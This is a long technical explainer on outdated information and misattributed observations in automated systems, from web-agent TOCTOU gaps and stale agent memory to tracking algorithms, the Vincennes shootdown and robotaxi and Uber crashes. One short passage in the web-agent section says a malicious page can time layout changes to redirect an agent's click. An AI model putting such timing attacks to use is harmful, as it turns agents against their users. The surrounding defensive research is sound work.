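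In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes its vehicles' difficulties with closed freeways but does not attribute them to outdated maps. In six events in Phoenix on April 11 and 19, Waymo vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to improve the vehicles' response to closures. On May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on June 8 it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

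Waymo wrote that the vehicles in Phoenix "did not recognize" the signs. It attributed the Bay Area entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise a sign is a missed detection, and ranking a closed lane below another hazard is an error in choosing the action. Neither is an error caused by old data. Waymo left the form's cause field blank in both the June 17 version and the amended July 2 version.

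On June 16, Waymo began installing the new software, which was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones in advance. Those changes would help a car with outdated information, so old data may have contributed in Phoenix, but the filing doesn't establish that. Freeway driving resumed on June 25.

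Closed-lane incidents continued after the remedy. Citing the next filing, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo vehicles were involved in eight between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. California barred the company from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles, including some with a newer generation of the driving system. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy. Waymo referred to "unusual circumstances", so it is unclear whether the autumn entries had the same causes as those in spring.

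### The check-to-use gap

The facts a software agent tracks can change abruptly, with no physical limit such as a maximum acceleration. A bank balance can fall from $5,000 to zero between two readings, and the agent can't predict this from the earlier balance. The risk of acting on an outdated fact depends on the check-to-use gap, which is the time between reading a fact and acting on it.

In ordinary programs, security researchers call this problem "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case, in which a program checks that it may open a file and then opens it by name. If someone makes the name refer to another file in between, the program opens a file it never checked. Operating systems let programs avoid this by holding on to the file itself instead of its name, or by combining the check and the use in one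 indivisible step.

A web-browsing agent has no such step. It captures the page, then a language model takes seconds to choose an action while the page keeps changing. In an example from the Forbes home page, an ad loads over the spot the agent has decided to click, so the click opens the ad. A person would usually see the change and wait.

Jiang and colleagues define the failure precisely. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent checks it, s_u the state when the action takes effect, and Bind(a, s) the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when:

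s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

A page change that the agent hasn't seen causes a wrong click only if it changes what is at the spot the agent clicks. If a headline changes at the top of the page while the agent clicks "Save" further down, the click still lands on "Save". If a cookie banner pushes everything down and "Delete" moves to where "Save" was, the same click lands on "Delete".

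Their benchmark, DynWeb, covers three kinds of change. The layout can shift, as with the banner. The data can change while the layout stays the same, for example when a price rises after the agent has compared it with the user's budget but before it clicks "Buy". Or something can expire, such as a one-time code. An expired code fits the definition less well, since the agent still types it into the intended box, but it can trap the agent in a loop of failed retries.

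DynWeb combines artificial pages with real websites and changes them on a fixed schedule, so that every agent faces the same changes. It tested ten popular open-source agents, some of which read the page's underlying structure while others worked from screenshots, and found that vulnerability to such changes was widespread. Agents that click at screen coordinates are the most obviously exposed to layout shifts, but agents that select elements by identifier can also go wrong if the page reuses an identifier or hides an element. The changes can be innocent, or the owner of a malicious page can time them to redirect an agent.

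The proposed defence is a validator that runs alongside the agent and records changes to the page's structure and layout while the model selects an action. Just before the action takes effect, the validator checks whether any of these changes could affect it. If so, it cancels the action and notifies the user. This shortens the gap between the last check of the page and the action from seconds to about a tenth of a second. Jiang and colleagues report that the validator substantially reduces unintended actions and adds negligible running time.

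If a page changes in a relevant way once a minute on average, at random moments, the chance of such a change is roughly 8% within a 5-second gap and less than 0.2% within 0.1 s. The real risk with a 5-second gap is often higher, because pages change most just after they load, which is when agents tend to read them. The validator also detects only changes on the page, so it misses a price that a shop raises in its database without refreshing the page, or a code that expires without any visible sign. Cancelling an action also interrupts the task, so the validator's usefulness depends on separating harmful changes from harmless ones, as the guards discussed under "Acting safely when the estimate may be wrong" do.

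### The gap between two tool calls

The same gap exists when an agent uses tools instead of a browser. For example, an assistant might find a free hour in a calendar with one call, but a colleague could take the slot before the next call books it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench to study such sequences. They started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, an existing test environment with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools, and kept 66 after removing those designed to test another kind of attack and those that needed only one tool call.

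They then checked the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand to see whether a later call relied on something an earlier call had read. This was true in 56 of the 66 tasks. The pattern is therefore common in ordinary office work, but this figure is not a failure rate, because a vulnerable sequence does harm only if the information changes after it is read and before the later call relies on it.

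Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the agent's main model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor designed to detect risky pairs of tools caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences when given the correct calls for each task, and 14% when given the agent's own calls. It classified the pairs using only the tool descriptions, without the user's request.

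Merging two risky calls into one tool worked much better. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 s to 0.07 s, because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. Merging therefore suits simple checks, such as booking an hour if it is free, but not decisions that need the model's judgment, such as reading a customer's complaint and deciding whether a refund is fair.

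With all three defences, the gap fell by 95%, and the share of completed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The second result is less solid because, with 66 tasks, it is a difference of only about three runs. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, since a monitor that caught 14% of those 55 would flag about 12% of the 66.

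### Remembered facts that are no longer true

An agent with long-term memory may use a fact months after reading it. Such agents usually store statements from past conversations and retrieve those whose wording is most similar to a new question. This similarity does not indicate which statement is current. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, who rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and then for TotalEnergies. If an agent has stored both facts and is asked which team Sagan rides for now, both match the question about equally well.

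Murshed tested this on 468 real facts that had changed over time, such as a player's team or the holder of an office. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Choosing the more recent of the two best matches put the current version first for 92.5%. But the old version usually remained among the five statements passed to the language model, and one of the two models tested gave worse answers with this change than without it.

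A further comparison isolated the effect of the statements returned after the first. Two methods of managing memory ranked the same statement first for every question and differed only in what followed it. When the statements carried no dates, accuracy differed between the methods by 29.5 points for one model and 65.6 for the other.

Overwriting the old version avoids the problem, provided the software can tell that two statements concern the same fact, which is again a problem of data association. A method that matched names exactly put the current version first 97% of the time when every statement used full names, but only 17% of the time when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard".

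People often don't announce that a fact has changed. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't contradict the first, but an assistant that then suggests a cycling route has failed to update its belief. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, set within conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (roughly 100,000 words). In half of them, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, the change affects a different fact, as with the broken leg.

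Each scenario comes with three test questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second is worded as if it does, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user supposedly rides every day. The third mentions neither the old fact nor the current one, but the right answer depends on the current one, as with a request for a commuting plan for the week. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55.2% correct overall, the best of the existing systems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. The table compares Gemini with CUPMem, a prototype memory system that Chao and colleagues built on the much weaker GPT-4o mini.

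| Test | Gemini, same fact | Gemini, knock-on effect | CUPMem, same fact | CUPMem, knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the old fact no longer holds | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Reject a request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Give advice that fits the new situation | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini usually answered correctly when asked whether a fact had changed, but its responses followed the outdated version when the user assumed it was still true. Instructions to agents often contain such assumptions. For example, "Send it to my office" assumes that the user still works there.

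CUPMem checks each incoming message against the stored facts and marks any facts that no longer hold, so they can't serve as premises later. It raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of its advantage over Gemini comes from rejecting false assumptions. It did worse at giving suitable advice, the test closest to what an agent does in practice.

Failure to retrieve the new information explains only part of the poor results. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems tested, retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases for the first two tests. Even with that evidence, it answered wrongly in 99% of cases when the request assumed the old fact. The error began earlier, when LightMem stored the new message. In 60.5% of cases, the conflicting old memory was among its closest matches, but it marked only 3.3% of those memories for updating.

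These scores measure only answers and advice, because no system in the test booked or bought anything. Some scenarios also require a bold inference. In one, a user who had settled in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot. The assistant is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, though a careful assistant might reasonably ask first.

*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a later method that revises the agent's draft answer to account for the changed fact. The method raised the score under STALE's strict protocol from 0.686 to 0.736 but did not improve results on a harder set of cases.

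Correcting memory too aggressively also causes errors. If the user's leg heals in two months, an assistant that has deleted every memory of cycling will be wrong again. *PACMI* (2026) tests for this with 100 cases in which new evidence undermines one memory and the conclusions that rest on it. Each case also includes a related, still valid memory that the agent has to leave unchanged.

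## Attaching an observation to the wrong object

A laser scanner measures where objects are but doesn't identify them, so the software has to work out which object each measurement came from. This step, called data association, is trivial on an empty road but much harder at a busy crossing, where a dozen people pass within arm's reach of each other.

### From readings to tracks

Most trackers first predict where each object should appear on the next scan, as the Kalman filter does. The software then sets a region called a gate around each prediction and ignores any reading outside it when updating that track. The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed because its gate had shifted away from the Scud.

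The width of the gate depends on how uncertain the prediction and the reading are. The software measures the gap between them as a squared statistical distance:

d² = (reading − prediction)² / (predicted variance + reading variance)

In the cyclist example from the first section, the software predicted a position of 20 m with a variance of 4. If the scanner's variance is 1, a reading of 23 m has a d² of 9 / 5 = 1.8. A common gate accepts readings within three standard deviations of the prediction, or a d² of up to 9. Here that range is 13.3 to 26.7 m. If the variances are right, the gate excludes a genuine reading only about three times in 1,000. A stray reflection at 50 m has a d² of 180, so the software discards it. Without a gate, the Kalman filter would have used it. In two or three dimensions, a matrix replaces the variances, and engineers call d the Mahalanobis distance.

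A gate wide enough to keep a cyclist who swerves also admits readings from the cyclist's neighbours. The gate widens whenever a track goes without readings, because the variance of the prediction grows. In the earlier example, the gate reaches 5 m to each side one step after an update and 10 m after ten steps. A run of missed detections therefore makes a wrong match more likely when readings resume.

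Next, the software scores every reading that falls inside a gate. It uses statistical distance because the nearest track in metres isn't always the best match. Suppose a reading lies 2 m from a track whose combined variance is 1, and 3 m from another whose combined variance is 9. The squared statistical distances are 4 and 1, so the reading fits the more distant track better. Many trackers also add the logarithm of the variance to the score, since otherwise readings could be assigned to a track just because its position is uncertain. That changes the scores to 4 and 3.2, so the more distant track still fits better. Trackers that use cameras often add a term for appearance, such as the colour of a jacket.

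The software then assigns each reading to at most one track and updates the tracks. A leftover reading starts a tentative track, which the software typically confirms after matching it to readings in three of the last five scans. A track that gets no reading continues on prediction alone for a few scans before the software deletes it. The next section covers deletion and the loss of a track's history when the software reclassifies the object.

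### Why the cheapest match can be wrong

Suppose the software is tracking two pedestrians, A and B, and receives two readings. The table gives the squared statistical distance for each possible match.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A | 1 | 2 |
| Pedestrian B | 1.5 | 9 |

A simple program makes the match with the lowest mismatch score first. It gives reading 1 to pedestrian A, with a score of 1, which leaves reading 2 for pedestrian B, with a score of 9, for a total of 10. Giving reading 2 to A and reading 1 to B lowers the total to 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and swaps the pedestrians' identities.

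The pairing with the lower total is more plausible. A could easily have produced either reading, but B could hardly have produced reading 2, so reading 1 is probably B's and reading 2 is A's. A program that looks at one match at a time can't use this reasoning. With a slightly narrower gate, it would make a different mistake. Reading 2 would fall outside B's gate, so B would get no reading and the program would start a third track for a person who doesn't exist.

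The software can also use the totals to calculate how confident it should be in its choice. If both people are present, the scanner has detected both and all the variances are equal, the probability of an assignment is proportional to e raised to minus half its total. The odds in favour of the assignment with the lower total are then e^3.25, or about 26 to 1, a probability of 96%. A car that faced one such choice a minute would get about two an hour wrong.

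Two tracks and two readings can be matched one-to-one in only two ways, but ten of each can be matched in about 3.6 million. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the lowest total mismatch without trying them all. The difficulty is usually that the best assignment may be only slightly better than the next best.

### Three ways to handle a close call

Suppose two cyclists cross paths, and the two possible assignments cost 3.5 and 4. By the same formula, their probabilities are 56% and 44%.

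The simplest method, global nearest neighbour, commits to the more likely assignment. It is fast enough for hundreds of objects and works well when they are far apart. Here it would be wrong 44% of the time, and it doesn't record that uncertainty. The filter reduces the variance of both tracks as if the match were certain, and each track then predicts from the wrong cyclist's position. Later readings will seem to confirm the mistake, because each track now has a real cyclist near where it predicts one.

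Probabilistic data association instead moves each track towards the average of all the readings in its gate, weighted by their probabilities, and increases the track's variance to reflect how much the readings disagree. This suits a single object among false alarms, because a doubtful reading has only a small effect. When two real objects are close together, it can pull both tracks into the space between them. If the cyclists are at 10 m and 11 m and the software gives its predictions no weight, the 56:44 split puts one track at 10.44 m and the other at 10.56 m, only 12 cm apart. The joint version of the method, which weighs complete assignments for several tracks at once, also takes a lot of computation in a crowd because there are so many possible assignments.

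A multiple-hypothesis tracker keeps both assignments, each with its own set of tracks, and waits for more readings. Suppose the less likely assignment, at 44%, is the true one, and each later scan fits it twice as well as the other. Its probability rises to 96% in five scans, or half a second at ten scans a second. Keeping both assignments takes more memory and computing time. If every scan allows two choices, the tracker has 1,024 histories after ten scans and over a million after 20. It therefore has to delete the least likely ones, and it may delete the right one before a decisive reading comes. If two cyclists look and move alike, a decisive reading may never come.

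The car may also have to act before then. Multiple-hypothesis trackers typically pass only the most probable history to the rest of the system, so the planner, which chooses the car's speed, receives one set of tracks without the tracker's uncertainty about them. Those tracks can change abruptly when another history becomes the most probable.

None of the three is best for every purpose. When a car is deciding whether to brake, committing to the wrong match between two similar cyclists may do no harm, because each cyclist's position still has a track. Averaging may do more harm here, even though it represents the uncertainty better, because it can make both cyclists' positions inaccurate.

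### When mistaken identity matters

Association errors and false alarms leave four kinds of faulty track.

| Error | What happens | Usually harmless if | Dangerous if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity swap | Two tracks exchange the objects they follow | The objects move alike | They differ in speed or intention |
| Split track | One object gets a new track partway through | Only its present position matters | The agent needs its speed or past behaviour |
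| Merged track | One track covers two objects | They stay together | They separate |
| Ghost track | A track follows nothing real | It is far from the agent's path | It makes the agent brake or swerve |

A swap between two tracks first corrupts their velocity estimates. Suppose one pedestrian is waiting at the kerb while another crosses at 1.5 m/s. If their tracks swap as they pass, the software will predict that the waiting pedestrian will be 1.5 m into the road a second later and that the crossing pedestrian will stand still. The jump in position can add a further error. If the swap moves a track 1 m sideways between scans 0.1 s apart, the apparent speed is 10 m/s, and the filter will include part of that in its velocity estimate.

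New readings correct the velocities fairly soon, but they may not correct conclusions the software drew from a longer history. If the first pedestrian has let two cars pass, the software may predict that this person will keep waiting. After a swap, it applies that prediction to someone who is walking across the road.

A split, by contrast, discards a good history, so the new track has a position but no velocity. If each reading has a typical error of 0.1 m, the velocity calculated from two readings 0.1 s apart has a typical error of 1.4 m/s. That is about walking pace, so the estimate can't yet show whether a pedestrian is walking or standing. After a full second of readings, the error falls to about 0.1 m/s.

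Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, argue that for short-term motion prediction a tracker must avoid mixing the paths of different objects, but that joining one object's fragments into a long track matters little. In sports analysis, by contrast, they say that keeping each player's identity may matter more than detecting every player in every frame. Their point about motion prediction holds once a new track has had time to settle, but in the first second after an object's track splits, the missing history matters a great deal, particularly if the object is a car that is already close.

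Security researchers have shown that an attacker can deliberately cause association errors, making a track drift away from its object or attach to something else.

### How researchers score trackers

Researchers score a tracker by running it on video in which people have marked the true position and identity of every object in every frame. The three most common scores give different weights to detection and association, and the best tracker by one score may not be the best by another.

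MOTA (multi-object tracking accuracy) dates from a 2006 workshop and counts errors frame by frame:

MOTA = 1 − (missed detections + false alarms + identity switches) / true positions

An identity switch occurs in a frame when the tracker gives an object a different track number from the one it had when last detected. The switch counts once, however long the object keeps the new number.

IDF1 pairs each real object with at most one track for the whole video. It then counts the frames in which the paired object and track coincide:

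IDF1 = matched frames / (matched frames + ½ unmatched true positions + ½ unmatched detections)

HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy), which Luiten and colleagues introduced, gives detection and association equal weight:

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms. AssA measures how well tracks stay matched to their objects. For each correct detection, it divides the number of frames in which that track and that object coincide by the number of frames that contain either one, then averages the results. The full score repeats the calculation at 19 levels of strictness about position, which all give the same result if every detection is in exactly the right place.

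Suppose one pedestrian is visible for 100 frames. Tracker X detects the pedestrian in every frame but starts a new track every 25 frames. Tracker Y follows the pedestrian on one track for the first 60 frames and misses the last 40. Tracker Z also follows the pedestrian on one track for the first 60 frames, then on a new track for the next 30, and misses the last 10.

| Tracker | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
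|---|---|---|---|
| X: all frames, four tracks | **0.97** | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Y: 60 frames, one track | 0.60 | **0.75** | 0.60 |
| Z: 90 frames, two tracks | 0.89 | 0.63 | **0.67** |

Each score has a different winner. MOTA hardly penalises X, since three switches count the same as three missed frames. IDF1 credits X with only one of its four tracks and counts the other 75 detections as errors. Y is Z with its second track deleted, so it misses the pedestrian in 30 more frames, yet Y has the higher IDF1. Luiten and colleagues criticise IDF1 because detecting more can lower the score.

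For a car about to cross the pedestrian's path, X may well be the best of the three, although HOTA ranks it last. Luiten and colleagues accept that priorities differ, and say that a driver-assistance system most needs to detect every pedestrian and avoid reporting any who aren't there, so they also report the parts of HOTA separately. The review *In Pursuit of Many* (2022) calls this separation a key strength because it lets researchers distinguish fragmented tracks from merged or switched ones.

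In the HOTA paper's user study, HOTA agreed with people's judgments of tracking quality better than MOTA or IDF1 did, particularly when those people were tracking researchers. But they were judging whole videos, not whether a car would have hit anyone, and all three scores average over every object in the scene. If a tracker follows 20 people over 1,000 frames and its only error is to swap two people's identities halfway through, it scores 0.9999 on MOTA, 0.95 on IDF1 and 0.966 on HOTA. If it reverses the swap after five frames, HOTA rises above 0.999. At ten frames a second, the swap then lasts half a second, and one of the two people may step off the kerb during that time.

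### The reused track number on the USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus climbing on its usual route from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, which several of them believed was descending towards the ship. The cruiser's radar had tracked the aircraft accurately throughout. Two association errors occurred after the radar stage, and investigators still disagree about one of them.

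The undisputed error concerns the signal used to identify the aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, and the airliner was sending a code in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the officer responsible for identification selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The track's symbol moved towards the ship, but the gate that determined where the equipment listened for transponder replies stayed near the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered in Mode II, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and the officer attributed the reply to the airliner. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day could have carried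 the signal to the ship.

This was a gating failure, in the terms used above. The gate was in the right place at first, but the operator had to move it by hand as the aircraft flew.

The disputed error involves track numbers, which US and allied ships shared over a data link. The inquiry's time line, given here in Greenwich Mean Time, shows how the same number referred first to one aircraft and later to another.

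| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | Vincennes reports the airliner as track 4474 |
| 06:48 | The frigate Sides reports the same airliner as 4131. The system on Vincennes recognises the match, adopts 4131 and drops 4474 |
| 06:51 | The British destroyer Manchester reports a friendly strike aircraft, over 100 miles away, as 4474 |
| 06:52 | An operator on Vincennes calls up 4474 for five seconds. It is 110 nautical miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots |
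| 06:54 | Vincennes fires at 4131, which is 10 nautical miles away at 12,950 feet, flying at 385 knots |

The system was right to merge the two reports of the airliner, but a number the crew had just been using became available to another aircraft within minutes.

Captain Will Rogers, who commanded Vincennes, believed that a change in the airliner's track number misled him. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis based partly on interviews with Rogers, reports that he asked what 4474 was doing as the airliner came within about 20 nautical miles, unaware that its number had changed. Someone typed in 4474 and got the data of a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft, which was fast and descending. The system had given no alert when it changed the number. Selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen would have brought up the right aircraft, because the system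 also gave each track an internal number, invisible to the crew, and the airliner's never changed.

Rogers's account fits the speed well. Crew members remembered 445 or 450 knots, which is close to the strike aircraft's 448 and well above the airliner's 385. The altitude is harder to explain, since they remembered about 7,800 feet and the strike aircraft was at 11,900 when the operator called it up. The Department of Defense inquiry noted that the airliner passed through 7,800 feet only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

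The timing also casts doubt on Rogers's account. According to the inquiry, the altitudes that reached Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45. The system had already dropped the strike aircraft's track by then, so the later reports of a descent could not have come from reading that track. But some of the crew recalled hearing of a descent earlier, at about 20 nautical miles. If they were right, a reading from the wrong aircraft could have started the belief in a descent, and the tension of the moment could have sustained it.

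The inquiry concluded that no track crossover had occurred, on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. This doesn't settle the matter, because Rogers's complaint was about 4474, which the inquiry's own timeline shows was reused. The inquiry suggested instead that the false reports of descent came from the crew distorting the data under stress to fit what they expected, or from someone mishearing or misreading ranges as altitudes.

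Dotterway's statistical analysis supports Rogers. When she included the 4474 reading from 06:52 with the airliner's data, the correlation between altitude and range weakened from −0.997 to −0.293. This confirms that the reading came from another aircraft, but not that anyone passed it to Rogers. *The Vicennes incident*, written more than five years after the shootdown, treats the mix-up as one possible explanation. Cox (2018), writing in *The Fog of War* as director of the Navy's history office, treats it as fact and says the report of a descent was true "but for the wrong aircraft". The time line does not justify that confidence.

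Even if the mix-up happened as Rogers described, it may not have decided the outcome. Rogers told Dotterway that it was one factor. The inquiry listed 16 considerations behind the decision to fire, including that the aircraft had not answered radio warnings and had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian military also used. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 identification, because they would still have presumed the aircraft hostile. But the inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system, which showed a climbing aircraft with no Mode II code.

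A system can avoid the risk of reusing an identifier by waiting a few hours before reassigning a retired number, or by notifying everyone using the number that it now refers to something else. The section on records and accounts covers the same risk in business databases.

### Two joined vehicles: Waymo's towed truck

A tracker also has to work out what counts as one object. On December 11, 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix came up behind a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving along the centre turn lane, but the pickup was angled into the lane to the right, where the robotaxi was travelling. The robotaxi hit the pickup, the tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Neither robotaxi had passengers, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor.

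Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes the defect as an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. The pickup was being towed backwards, which put its steering axle at the rear, and the wheels on that axle were turned. The pickup therefore stayed at an angle to the tow truck and did not follow in its path. Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) calls this a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Waymo left the cause field in the recall report blank and did not say what motion the software had predicted.

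Software could make two wrong predictions here. If it treats the pair as a truck and trailer, it would predict that the trailer will swing into line. If it treats the pickup as a separate vehicle, it would predict travel in the direction the wheels or body point, but this pickup was facing backwards. Both predictions would be reasonable for almost any other vehicle, and both could indicate that the lane was about to clear. A pickup 5.5 m long at an angle of 20 degrees takes up about 1.9 m more width than it would if straight, enough to block much of a lane.

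This may not have been an association error. Waymo never described it as one, and the software could have matched every reading to the right vehicle and still mispredicted its path. The case belongs here because association depends on prediction. If the software expects a vehicle to swing into line and the vehicle doesn't, the gate moves to the wrong place, and the readings that would correct the prediction may fall outside it. Nothing Waymo has published shows that this happened in Phoenix.

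Both robotaxis ran the same generation of software, and Waymo estimated that all 444 recalled systems had the defect. It began installing corrected software on December 20, nine days after the collisions, and finished on January 12, 2024.

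## Losing an object that is still there

When a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, a car's sensors stop detecting someone who is still there. Persistence is the assumption that an entity continues to exist when it is unseen or relabelled. Researchers also call it object permanence, a term from studies of how infants learn that a covered toy still exists.

*BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states persistence as a rule for driving software. The software's current estimate must include every road user it has previously observed, even if the sensors no longer detect them. The paper reports that in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, about 30% of road users are unobservable at any given moment because they are blocked from view or out of range. Applied literally, the rule would keep every road user the car had ever passed in the estimate, so trackers also need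 a rule for when to remove them.

### How long to keep an unseen track

A tracker that gets no reading for an object can keep moving the track at its last estimated velocity, which engineers call coasting. Most trackers do this for a fixed number of scans and then delete the track. In *Multi-target tracking algorithms in 3D* (2012), a target counts as lost after three failed matches in a row. *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) uses a similar rule with an adjustable limit, and *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) calls counting missed scans the most common method. *Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) puts the typical limit at less than five.

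A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s takes 3.3 seconds to pass behind a van 5 m long, so a sensor that scans ten times a second misses the pedestrian for 33 scans. Even a tracker with a limit of five missed scans deletes the pedestrian's track before they have walked a metre behind the van.

Bayes' rule shows why counting misses is not enough. Suppose the software is 99% sure that a pedestrian is present. If its scanner has the error rates of the sensor in the first section, five independent misses at a spot in plain view lower the probability to about 0.1%, and deleting the track is reasonable. If the spot is behind the van, the scanner would detect nothing whether or not the pedestrian was there, so the probability stays at 99% until the pedestrian has had time to go somewhere else. A tracker that only counts misses treats the two cases alike. To distinguish them, it would have to work out which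 parts of the scene its sensors can't see.

If the tracker deletes a pedestrian's track too early, it creates a new one when the pedestrian reappears. *3D Multi-Object Tracking* starts each new track with a velocity of zero, so when someone walks out from behind the van at 1.5 m/s, the tracker initially estimates that they are standing still.

If the tracker deletes a track too late, the car may react to someone who isn't there. Suppose the pedestrian stops behind the van to unlock it. The coasting track continues into the road, and the car brakes for it. The tracker may also assign someone else's readings to the track.

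Early deletion is by far the more common error in the recordings Wang and colleagues examined. The CenterPoint tracker made 2,891 identity switches among vehicles in part of Waymo's public dataset, 2,890 of them because it had deleted a track too soon. Wang and colleagues' own tracker, which never deletes a track and predicts hidden objects' positions with an ordinary Kalman filter, made 114 switches. Each recording lasts only 20 seconds, so the tracker never had to keep a track for longer than that.

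Compared with a similar tracker that deleted tracks after two missed frames, the rate of switches fell by about 96% for vehicles but only about 72% for pedestrians, probably because people stop and turn more abruptly than cars do.

This method preserves a vehicle's identity, but it does not give the rest of the system a hidden vehicle's position. Wang and colleagues output only tracks that match a detection in the current frame, so that predictions for hidden objects don't count as false alarms. A planner that received this output could not slow down for someone behind a van.

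*SimpleTrack* (2021) uses low-confidence detections, which partly hidden objects often produce, to continue existing tracks but not to start new ones. This reduced early deletions by 86% for vehicles and 70% for pedestrians. Early deletion still caused 88% of the remaining switches for vehicles and 72% for pedestrians, and the method can't help when an object produces no detection.

*RobMOT* (2024) replaces the count with an uncertainty limit, deleting a track when its position uncertainty exceeds 4 m in either horizontal direction. Ghost tracks are based on few readings, so they tend to reach the limit quickly. If the object keeps a steady speed and the velocity errors are those from the previous section, a track with two readings would reach 4 m in about 3 seconds, and one with a full second of readings would reach it in 40 seconds. Allowing for braking and turning would shorten both times,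 but the track with more readings would still last longer.

### The Tempe crash

A track can also lose its history while the sensors are still detecting the object. On the evening of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS) hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

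The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's estimates. This table condenses the one in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | Other (from the laser scanner) | Static |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Static |
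| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. When the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software assumed it would stay where it was and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path.

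Each time the software relabeled the woman walking across the road, it therefore treated her as if it had no earlier positions for her. It repeatedly predicted that she would stay still, although her successive positions showed her approaching the SUV's lane.

The software also mispredicted her path when it kept its history. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, which gave the software about a second of usable history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal it had assigned to a bicycle apparently outweighed the direction she was moving. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

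At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

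When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

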